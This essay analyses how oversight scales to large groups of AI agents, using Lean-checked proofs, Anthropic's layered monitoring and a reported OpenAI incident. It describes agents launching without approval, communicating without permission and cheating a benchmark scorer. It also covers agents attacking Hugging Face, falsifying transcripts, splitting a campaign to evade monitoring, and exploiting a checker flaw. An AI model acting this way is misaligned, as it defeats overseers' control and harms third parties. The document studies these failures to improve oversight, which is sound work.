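Suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, either agent on its own would wait for the manager's approval. If both campaigns run, they share a budget and their total value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each would be worth alone.

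1. Agent 1 considers what to do if agent 2 launches without asking. Adding its own campaign would change the total from u₂ to 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, a difference of 0.4(u₁ − u₂).
2. It expects this difference to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384.
3. The variance of the difference is only 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls from 0.5 to 0.16.
4. Because 0.384 is above 0.16, agent 1 launches too. If it asked, the manager might choose to run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money.

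Agent 2 reasons the same way, so the only stable outcome is that both launch without approval, although each would expect to do better if both waited. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed this problem.

The proof also shows that if the total value is u₁ + u₂, so that neither campaign affects what the other is worth, agents that would each wait alone also wait together, however many there are. Separate budgets would therefore solve the problem in this example. The model assumes that agents can override the off switch, decide at the same moment and cannot talk to each other. The proof establishes that corrigible agents can form an incorrigible group, but it doesn't measure how often real agents do.

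Pressure from a majority can have a similar effect. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 copies of a model choosing between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others currently thought and chose again. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one curve fitted nearly all the choices. If m is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance of choosing the first is

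P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(c(m + b))]

Here c is the strength of conformity and b is the model's own preference for the first opinion. With c = 2 and a mild preference of b = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If only 5% of the group holds that opinion, the agent chooses it just 4% of the time, so the minority doesn't recover. With a stronger preference of b = 0.5, an agent facing the same 5% minority chooses the first opinion 17% of the time, and the group drifts back to it. For c = 2, the minority recovers only if b is above about 0.27.

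By this measure, groups could get stuck on the opinion they would not normally favour for about 60% of the pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. Temporarily adding agents that never changed their minds could also move a group to that opinion permanently. On one question, 35 such agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, which kept the new opinion after they left. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

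De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck groups misaligned, but many of the questions were political and had no agreed answer. The agents also saw only a count of opinions, without arguments, and had no memory of earlier rounds. The result is most worrying for pre-deployment tests, since testing a model alone doesn't show how it will answer when it sees a majority opinion. A monitor could still read the answers during deployment, if it could identify the relevant ones.

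*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 15 kinds of group failure, including sellers that drift into high prices, agents that monopolise cheap computing, majorities that override an expert, and deference to a supposed authority. Telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion was often not enough while the environment still rewarded unfairness or collusion. Confusion over roles was worst when instructions were moderately vague; agents followed clear instructions and adapted to very vague ones. The researchers built a separate scenario for each risk, so the results show that these failures are possible but not how common they are in ordinary use.

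Anthropic found that teams of agents in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. In 2025, the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to other Claude agents. According to Anderson, this defeated Anthropic's monitoring because no single task revealed the campaign. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without permission.

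### How easily bad behaviour spreads

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent's bad idea could spread through a whole group, which would make larger groups dangerous even if their members behaved well at first. It found that such ideas can spread but are fairly easy to stop. In each trial, the researchers put one agent with an agenda into a coding team of six and counted how many of the others came to advocate that agenda in their own memory files. The researchers had used an automated search to refine the agent's instructions and make them as contagious as possible.

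Harmful ideas generally spread less than harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales. Gemini 3 Flash and two other models adopted the idea that AI should dominate people, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary. A short warning in the agents' instructions almost completely prevented them from adopting the ideas.

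The researchers also passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents, wiping each agent's memory between meetings except for what it had saved in files. Many ideas kept spreading but lost their content. A message about America's technological dominance became a remark about dependence on Linux servers. The search could produce messages that survived mostly intact, often by including an instruction to copy the text word for word. A monitor should easily detect this, since the same strange text appears in one agent's files after another.

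The number of contacts could still affect whether an idea spreads. If an infected agent converts a share p of the agents it meets, the number of infected agents grows when each one meets more than 1/p others. At p = 20%, that means more than five others. If a warning cut p to 1%, it would mean more than a hundred, which is impossible in a team of six but possible on a social network for agents.

Warnings may also work less well against behaviour that spreads without a slogan. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues found that models became more antisocial after playing social dilemma games together, especially when other players were malicious, and that reinforcing the original instructions did not fix this. Huang and colleagues may have had less success with warnings because a seller that obeys a warning against collusion gives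 up profit, whereas the agents in *Mind Viruses* lost nothing by rejecting an alien idea.

Newer models are a second reason for optimism, because Mythos 5 agents made truces and succeeded with scattered facts. But Mythos-class agents often locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not automatically bring better coordination. Skill at one shared task also does not guarantee skill at another. Sonnet 5 was the only model in the game experiment that could both share files and finish its work, yet its teams achieved only 12% of the possible value when they had to share a computing budget.

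## One thousand agents and a proof that a computer can check

The groups that built a fantasy game had no program to check its quality, but mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which an author writes out every step so that a computer can verify it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 of Anthropic's agents used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. This run is the strongest evidence so far that checking can keep up with a very large group.

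The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Checking the first proof by hand was slow. As Anthropic recounts, Andrew Wiles presented it in 1993, and a reviewer found a critical gap two months into an intensive check. Wiles spent a year trying to fix the gap. The version published in 1995 was 129 pages long.

### How Lean checks a proof

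Suppose an author wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Starting with a = 2m and b = 2n, the author has to name a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. Lean accepts the proof if the author names m + n and cites the rule of arithmetic that makes the equation true, but rejects it if the author names m × n. A fairly small program called the kernel checks every step this way, using fixed rules.

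Authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of results already proved in Lean. While drafting, they can fill a gap with the word "sorry", and Lean will report that the proof is incomplete. Lean can also list the axioms, or basic assumptions, that any finished theorem depends on. Mathlib uses three, so a longer list means the author has assumed something extra.

### From dozens of agents to a thousand

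Dozens of agents produced Anthropic's first computer-checked proof of the theorem, published in September 2026. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and the others could look up which statements were ready to work on.

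In the second run, published in November, Anthropic tested whether agents could manage without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. It made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, and gave them 60 statements to prove: the final theorem and 59 milestones leading to it. The agents shared a database and a code repository, and work passed through these in four steps.

1. A helper claims a task in the database, where agents also leave notes and record finished work.
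2. It writes a proof on its own branch of the repository and checks it with its own copy of Lean.
3. It asks to merge the proof into the main branch.
4. A grader, which is separate from the agents, checks the proofs of the 60 statements on the main branch.

| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
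| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Direction during the run | Occasional comments from people | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Who chose the intermediate statements | The agents | Researchers chose 59 milestones, and the agents chose the rest |

The second team was about nine times as fast, but this doesn't show that a thousand agents work more efficiently than a few dozen. The second team used a newer model, and Anthropic gave it the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved. Much of the difficulty in the first run was deciding what to prove next.

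The run does show that a group of this size can keep working together on a task that is easy to divide. Anthropic first ran the agents on one shared machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. This could happen without any agent making a mistake. Anthropic solved the problem by giving each agent its own small virtual machine.

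### Why the verdict doesn't depend on the group

In the formula for escaped errors, every extra agent adds another chance for a mistake to get past the overseer. But if the overseer catches every invalid step, d is 100%, and the chance of an escape is zero for any number of agents. Lean comes very close to this. It applies the same rules to the finished proof whether one agent or a thousand wrote it, and however careful or honest they were.

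Agents still made errors, and other agents caught many of them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents in the first run usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. But on the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued a case in words instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample. If both had missed the error, the group would have wasted time trying to prove something false, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of it.

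This means a lenient reviewer wastes only time and computing, whereas in most of the groups described so far it let bad work through to the user. Developers can therefore tolerate correlated errors here that would be dangerous elsewhere.

However, the check has to cover the whole proof. To save time, Prove2Me checked each theorem separately and assumed that the statements it relied on were true. If theorem A relied on theorem B, and B relied on A, both could pass this check although neither had been proved. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one agent therefore told the team that the theorem was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

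The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. It then ran two outside tools. One confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the intended statement and rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. The other, nanoda, a separately written version of the kernel, accepted every part of the proof.

A full build of the September proof takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores, about 2% of the time the agents took to write it. Checking time depends on the proof's length and difficulty, so the number of agents affects it only by changing these. A disorganised group could make checking slower by repeating itself. In the September proof, roughly two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word. The larger November team nevertheless wrote a proof one-seventh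 as long. If build time falls in proportion, that proof would take about 50 minutes to check on the same machine.

By the three tests, oversight of the mathematics more than kept pace as the group grew. The detection rate stayed near 100%, an agent could tell whether its own proof worked as soon as it compiled it, and the final check probably took less work with more agents.

### When the checker has a flaw

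A checker is equally reliable for groups of any size only if the agents can't exploit a fault in it. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, only a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how it works.

Lean can evaluate a program using its logical definition or its compiled code, and the two gave different results for one operation on text. When the operation was used to extract a single character at a position far past the end of the text, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire original. Together, these results imply that an empty text equals one that isn't empty. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction like this, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

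The kernel was sound. The false proof used an option that makes Lean trust the compiled code. This option appeared as a fourth entry in the list of axioms, where any reader of the list would have noticed it, but someone who looked only for the blue check marks would have missed it. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

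Trail of Bits found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code, so AI agents can evidently help to find such flaws. This matters more in a large group. If each of 1,000 agents had a one in 1,000 chance of finding an exploitable flaw, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. One discovery would be enough, because the agent could record it in the shared database for all the others to use.

Checking a proof with several separately written kernels reduces this risk. It is the same idea as N-version programming, and the kernels could share a fault, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. But a false proof would pass only if every kernel accepted it, and the reviewer can investigate if even one rejects it.

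### Seventeen million lines in a day

This approach was tested publicly on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a running record of the checks, Andrew Sutherland of MIT (2026) reports that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release, and that Lean's kernel had rechecked every one by about 18:17. The separate kernel nanoda then accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an AI coding tool from the same company. Dozens of people also compiled the proof themselves and obtained the same file for the kernels to check, so nobody has to rely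 on Claude Code's reports, which would be a serious weakness.

The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases its certification on four questions. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published them only nine days earlier as a standard for AI-written proofs, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026).

1. **Is the statement the right one?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.
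2. **Does the code compile?** It did, without errors.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** The community put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Alpöge's proof uses a version of Lean that contains the flaw Trail of Bits found. The proof could not have used the trick, though, because Sutherland's check of the main theorems listed only the three standard axioms.

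Computers can answer the last three questions, but people have to answer the first. How much work that takes depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, which existed before the proof did. A proof ten times as long would have needed more computer time without adding to the people's work.

The checks did not help anyone understand the argument. KIberblick noted two days after the release that nobody had yet understood the proof. Mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true, or to use the method elsewhere, still have to study the proof or have someone explain it to them.

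### Statements that say less than their names

It is harder to tell whether the intermediate results state the right theorems. The agents named some theorems in the September proof after Ribet, Mazur and others, but each covers only the special case that the argument needed. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. Lean doesn't check whether a theorem's name matches its statement, so a reader who trusts the name could build on a general result that the project has not proved.

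The final theorem doesn't have this problem because its statement takes one line and the project also derives Mathlib's version from it. Most work people would like to give agents has no such statement. A full description of what an online shop should do would be long, and its writers could easily leave out the case where one program stores amounts in cents and another reads them as dollars.

Software teams usually rely on tests instead. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code in the programming language C into instructions a computer can run. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The result could compile the Linux operating system and passed about 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

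But a compiler has to handle any program that someone might write, and a test suite covers only some of them. Carlini found that the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect, and he had to keep improving them as the agents' mistakes became clear. Late in the project, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. The pass rate didn't show that the compiler produced slow programs or that it needed outside help with one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

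The tests also affected how well the agents could work together. When they began compiling Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so the extra agents didn't help. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

Gaps in a checker also become more dangerous when agents are trying to score well on it. Lean gives them little room to exploit such gaps, but code that only looks right can pass a test suite. Some agents go further and try to deceive the scorer, as in the Hugging Face incident.

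### Watching how the agents behave

Checking that a proof is valid does not show how the agents obtained it. The September proof is public, so an agent with internet access might have copied parts of it, and Lean would have accepted them. Lean would also have accepted a proof from an agent that had broken into another company's computers to get more processing power.

Anthropic therefore needed a second kind of oversight, which Martin describes as several layers because no single one can contain a team of agents.

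- **Sandboxes.** Each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. Its only connection led to a gateway, which passed on requests to the AI model, the database and the repository.
- **A classifier.** This automated monitor checked every command and file edit before it ran.
- **An offline monitor.** This reviewed each of the team's actions separately from the live checks.

The sandboxes are most like Lean, since they enforce a fixed rule without having to judge an agent's intentions. They also scale well, because the gateway had to control 1,000 connections, one per agent, instead of one for every possible pair. Giving each agent its own machine, which had solved the overload problem, also made each agent easier to contain.

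But the agents could still influence one another through the database. A false note there could mislead 999 helpers, much as the empty file misled agents in the AI Village. If the note were about mathematics, Lean would limit the damage to wasted work, but only the behavioural monitors could catch a note that encouraged the helpers to get around a restriction.

The classifier's workload grows with the number of commands, so it stays proportional to the agents' own work. The classifier also stops harmful commands before they run, so it detects plainly dangerous actions with almost no delay. It is less suited to catching plans that agents divide among themselves, as in the GTG-1002 campaign. Anderson lists monitorability among the properties that may not carry over from individual agents to groups.

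Having a monitor read everything the agents write may be affordable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $40 per million tokens written and $8 per million read. At those prices, the November team's output would cost about $80,000, plus whatever the agents' reading cost. A monitor using the same model could read that output once for about $16,000, or $16 per agent. METR's Hugging Face investigation cost far more per transcript, but its purpose was to reconstruct what had happened, which takes more than one reading.

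On these assumptions, monitoring would cost at most a fifth as much as the work, whether there were ten agents or ten thousand. That ratio would rise if the monitor had to reread earlier actions for context or compare agents with one another, which it would need to do to detect most emergent failures.

The November run also tested these controls fairly gently. Martin calls it a toy experiment, and the agents had most of what they needed inside their sandboxes. Agents whose task was impossible without outside help would have more reason to look for a way out. Excerpts from the September run show agents admitting mistakes and warning colleagues against overclaiming, which is encouraging, but Claude chose most of the excerpts.

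Behavioural monitoring also depends on the agents in a way that proof checking does not. Taylor and colleagues found a decline in monitorability, in line with a warning that UK AISI had published in May. This decline does not affect Lean, which checks a more capable agent's proofs by the same rules.

Reviewing agents' actions afterwards can cover many records but still leave incidents undetected for months. After finding cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that its first review had missed a set of transcripts from models with internet access. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

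The scan narrowed the search to about 2% of the transcripts, and the review found all four known incidents again. The scan could cover so many transcripts because a simple program can search for a web address. A program has no equivalent text to search for when checking whether a thousand agents have begun to cooperate in a way nobody wanted.

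## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents began working together, although each was supposed to work alone. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were responsible.

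OpenAI was measuring the most its models could do, so it left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the monitors that read agents' reasoning "did not run" on these tests, so the incident does not show a large number of agents overwhelming a working monitor. Ordinary security tools did run, and several people at the company saw part of what was happening. The case is therefore better evidence about how people handle warnings, and about how much work it takes to reconstruct what a large group of agents did, than about the detection rate of AI monitors.

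### How isolated agents became a group

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

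These unsolved tasks led to most of what followed. OpenAI found in its technical report that they made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the group.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. This became the group's main message board.

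| Time since the first message | Agents that had posted | Messages, not counting files |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| About 5 days | About 1,200 | About 63,000 |

Twelve hundred agents can form 719,400 pairs, but the group sent fewer than one message for every eleven pairs. So few messages were enough because anyone on the board could read any of them.

The agents soon divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. METR believes that by working this way, the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent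 could not have achieved alone.

Most of this effort went into cheating. The agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained the flag and would have given their first cheat full marks.

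The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

On the morning of 11 July, after one agent reported a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents taking part rose rapidly from about 20%. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in.

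The 90% figure describes how readily agents that had already misbehaved slightly would do something much worse. It doesn't mean that nine in ten ordinary agents would join an attack. As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents in the test, and nearly all ran on one model, an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

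Many of the agents knew that they were going too far. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulative. But METR searched all the transcripts and found only between three and six agents that thought of alerting a person, none of which did so. An overseer that relied on these agents to report one another, as large computer networks rely on reports from their machines, would have received no reports.

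### The warnings that people saw

Agents had been leaving messages for one another since 12 May, during the training of several research models. The table lists the main chances to notice this.

| Date in 2026 | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July security response still did not know about the board |
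| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' traffic crashed an internal service, and responders found that somebody had taken it over | OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It cut off the attackers' access |
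| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the attack |

The detection delay depends on what counts as recognising the failure. About two weeks after the agents started exchanging messages, somebody at OpenAI saw them doing it. Responders traced an alert to a message board after 46 days. It took 69 days for the company to understand that its agents had formed a group and attacked another business.

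The most damaging mistake came in early July. Responders had identified a message board nine days earlier, although Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the board without detecting it. OpenAI says that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders handling the outage. They treated the problem as a broken service with a security flaw, fixed both, and approved new tests on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by the following afternoon. The research model had been trained while earlier boards existed, so erasing the messages did not remove what it had learned about using the boards.

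*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) attributes the delay to the way the evidence was divided. A researcher reading a transcript would see odd model behaviour, a security tool would flag suspicious use of credentials, and the people running the service would see an outage. Each of these suggests a different response, but none suggests stopping the test. Monitoring more agents produces more records but does not necessarily show how those records connect. Singh argues that extra reviewers help only if somebody combines their findings into a judgement about the whole test.

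The setting probably also made the warnings easier to dismiss. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe and attack software, so a security alert is less surprising than it would be in an accounting department. Hugging Face didn't have this problem, since nobody was supposed to be attacking its servers. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that Hugging Face used a language model to sort through security signals, and that the correlation between several of them revealed the intrusion. The company shut the agents out about two days after they first got in.

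By then the attack was already fading, for reasons unrelated to oversight. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why.

OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the attack if its agents had not also targeted the company's own systems. Its security tool raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Less than three hours later, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. When agents move this fast, a delay of even a few hours could let them reach the systems meant to monitor them.

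### Whether a monitor would have noticed sooner

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents hid very little in their reasoning. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. This behaviour was visible in a single transcript, unlike the silent price-matching in Anthropic's experiment.

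The size of the group would also have made it easier to discover. Extra agents make it more likely that some error escapes, but an overseer has to catch only one member to discover a group. Suppose a monitor detects just 5% of the agents that use the board, and its misses are independent. It would have a 40% chance of discovering a group of ten, and a 93% chance of discovering a group of 53, the number of agents that posted in the first three hours. This advantage disappears if the monitor can't detect this kind of behaviour at all, because it would then miss all 53 for the same reason.

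A monitor using Fable 5.2 could have read all 63,000 messages for about $50. This assumes an average of 100 tokens per message, or 6.3 million tokens in total, at Anthropic's price of $8 per million tokens read. But someone would first have had to know that the board existed and decide to monitor it.

OpenAI's claim has two weaknesses. The company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this behaviour, so a test on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. Also, an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. The security tool worked on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but staff let the test continue.

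Future agents might also be less open. At least 20% of the agents that METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% falsified some entries. All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, but if they had, a monitor that relied on it would have had much less evidence.

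### What it took to understand the group afterwards

OpenAI invited three outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It estimates the team used about $400,000 worth.

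The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files. If the average transcript had three million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours to read one. Reading all of them would take about a hundred years of full-time work.

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These agents searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

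Even if the twelve searches had used up all the credits, each would have cost only about $26 per transcript, compared with about $300 for the whole investigation. Looking for one known kind of behaviour is therefore far cheaper than reconstructing an incident. The investigators could pay for AI to read more, but they could not check the results any faster, so checking was a bigger constraint than money.

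The analysts made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice:

- One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A fourth, asked to review the case, suggested that the third might have made it sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

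The last case is the most troubling for oversight. METR found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make a group look better behaved or better coordinated than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that their analysts were lying to protect other agents, but said they could not rule it out. A model from another company might have shared fewer of the agents' blind spots.

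METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But the investigators had six days and could not have covered the material without AI.

### Why the first 285 transcripts were not enough

On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 of the 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in their set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

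A sample of that size includes an even smaller share of complete exchanges between agents. To follow an exchange, an investigator needs the transcripts of both the agent that wrote a message and the agent that acted on it. If each transcript independently has a 30% chance of being sampled, the sample will include both only 9% of the time. At 90% coverage, it will include both 81% of the time. Google's Dapper avoids this problem by keeping the complete record of every request it samples, but that requires knowing in advance which records belong together.

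For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators already had some of them. They repeated their check on the enlarged set and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

With the additional transcripts, the investigators could now follow the large group projects from beginning to end, and they discovered that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a group plan, was the name of an agent. Greenblatt said that the team's understanding of the group's goals had "shifted greatly" (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

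This was failure attribution on a far larger scale than in any benchmark. The investigators identified who started the board, who coordinated the attack and why most agents joined, but it took them until late August, more than six weeks after the attack.

### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI blames the attack on four patterns of behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that depended on a rare combination of circumstances.

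Training had encouraged some of these habits. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings more as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, so an overseer that tracked only that rate would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data.

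OpenAI announced four kinds of remedies in August. It is isolating risky workloads more strictly, so that breaking through one barrier should not be enough to reach the internet. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It is training agents to stop and report a broken task, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Finally, it is setting clearer rules on which warnings staff must pass on and who can stop a test. The company also paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published these plans.

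The rule for severe alerts may be the most important change. Responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under this rule, the 27 June test, which continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it, would have stopped unless somebody could show that it was safe. The rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, since work stops whenever staff can't explain one in time. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a slightly oversensitive monitor could put heavy pressure on staff to explain alerts away.

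OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that customers get. But the number of agents also matters. If the same factor applied to joining the message board, about a dozen of the 1,200 agents would still have joined, and one agent was enough to start the board.

### Whether the problem goes deeper

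One could conclude that ordinary security would have been enough. Stricter separation between agents would have prevented the first message board, and stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face caught the intruders by connecting signals its security systems already collected. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this conclusion, since it says that groups of attacking agents do not change basic security rules, such as giving each program as little access as possible.

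But the agents also used previously unknown flaws. OpenAI had just repaired the service they had taken over, and they found new ways around its controls almost as soon as the tests restarted. Good security would have made the incident less likely and probably much smaller. It is less clear that it would have contained agents this persistent indefinitely, and OpenAI now advises against relying on any single barrier.

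Anderson doubts that more monitoring during training will solve the problem. If an AI grader penalises bad behaviour that still helps agents score well, the agents may learn to hide it, or even to collude against the grader. Removing groups of misbehaving agents could have a similar effect, because those that survive will tend to be the most persistent and the hardest to detect. In this incident, agents rebuilt their board after OpenAI erased it, but there is no evidence yet that the erasure made them more secretive.

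Jackson and Ford criticize the investigation. OpenAI chose the investigators, the period they could study and the data they received. The investigators could not examine the weeks before 26 June, the later break-in at OpenAI, or the company's remedies, and they had no access to the model that drove the attack. METR adds that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. Singh wants evaluators to have enough time to verify the evidence and the right to examine a company's decisions as well as its agents. People made the decisions on 27 June and 7 July to let the tests continue.

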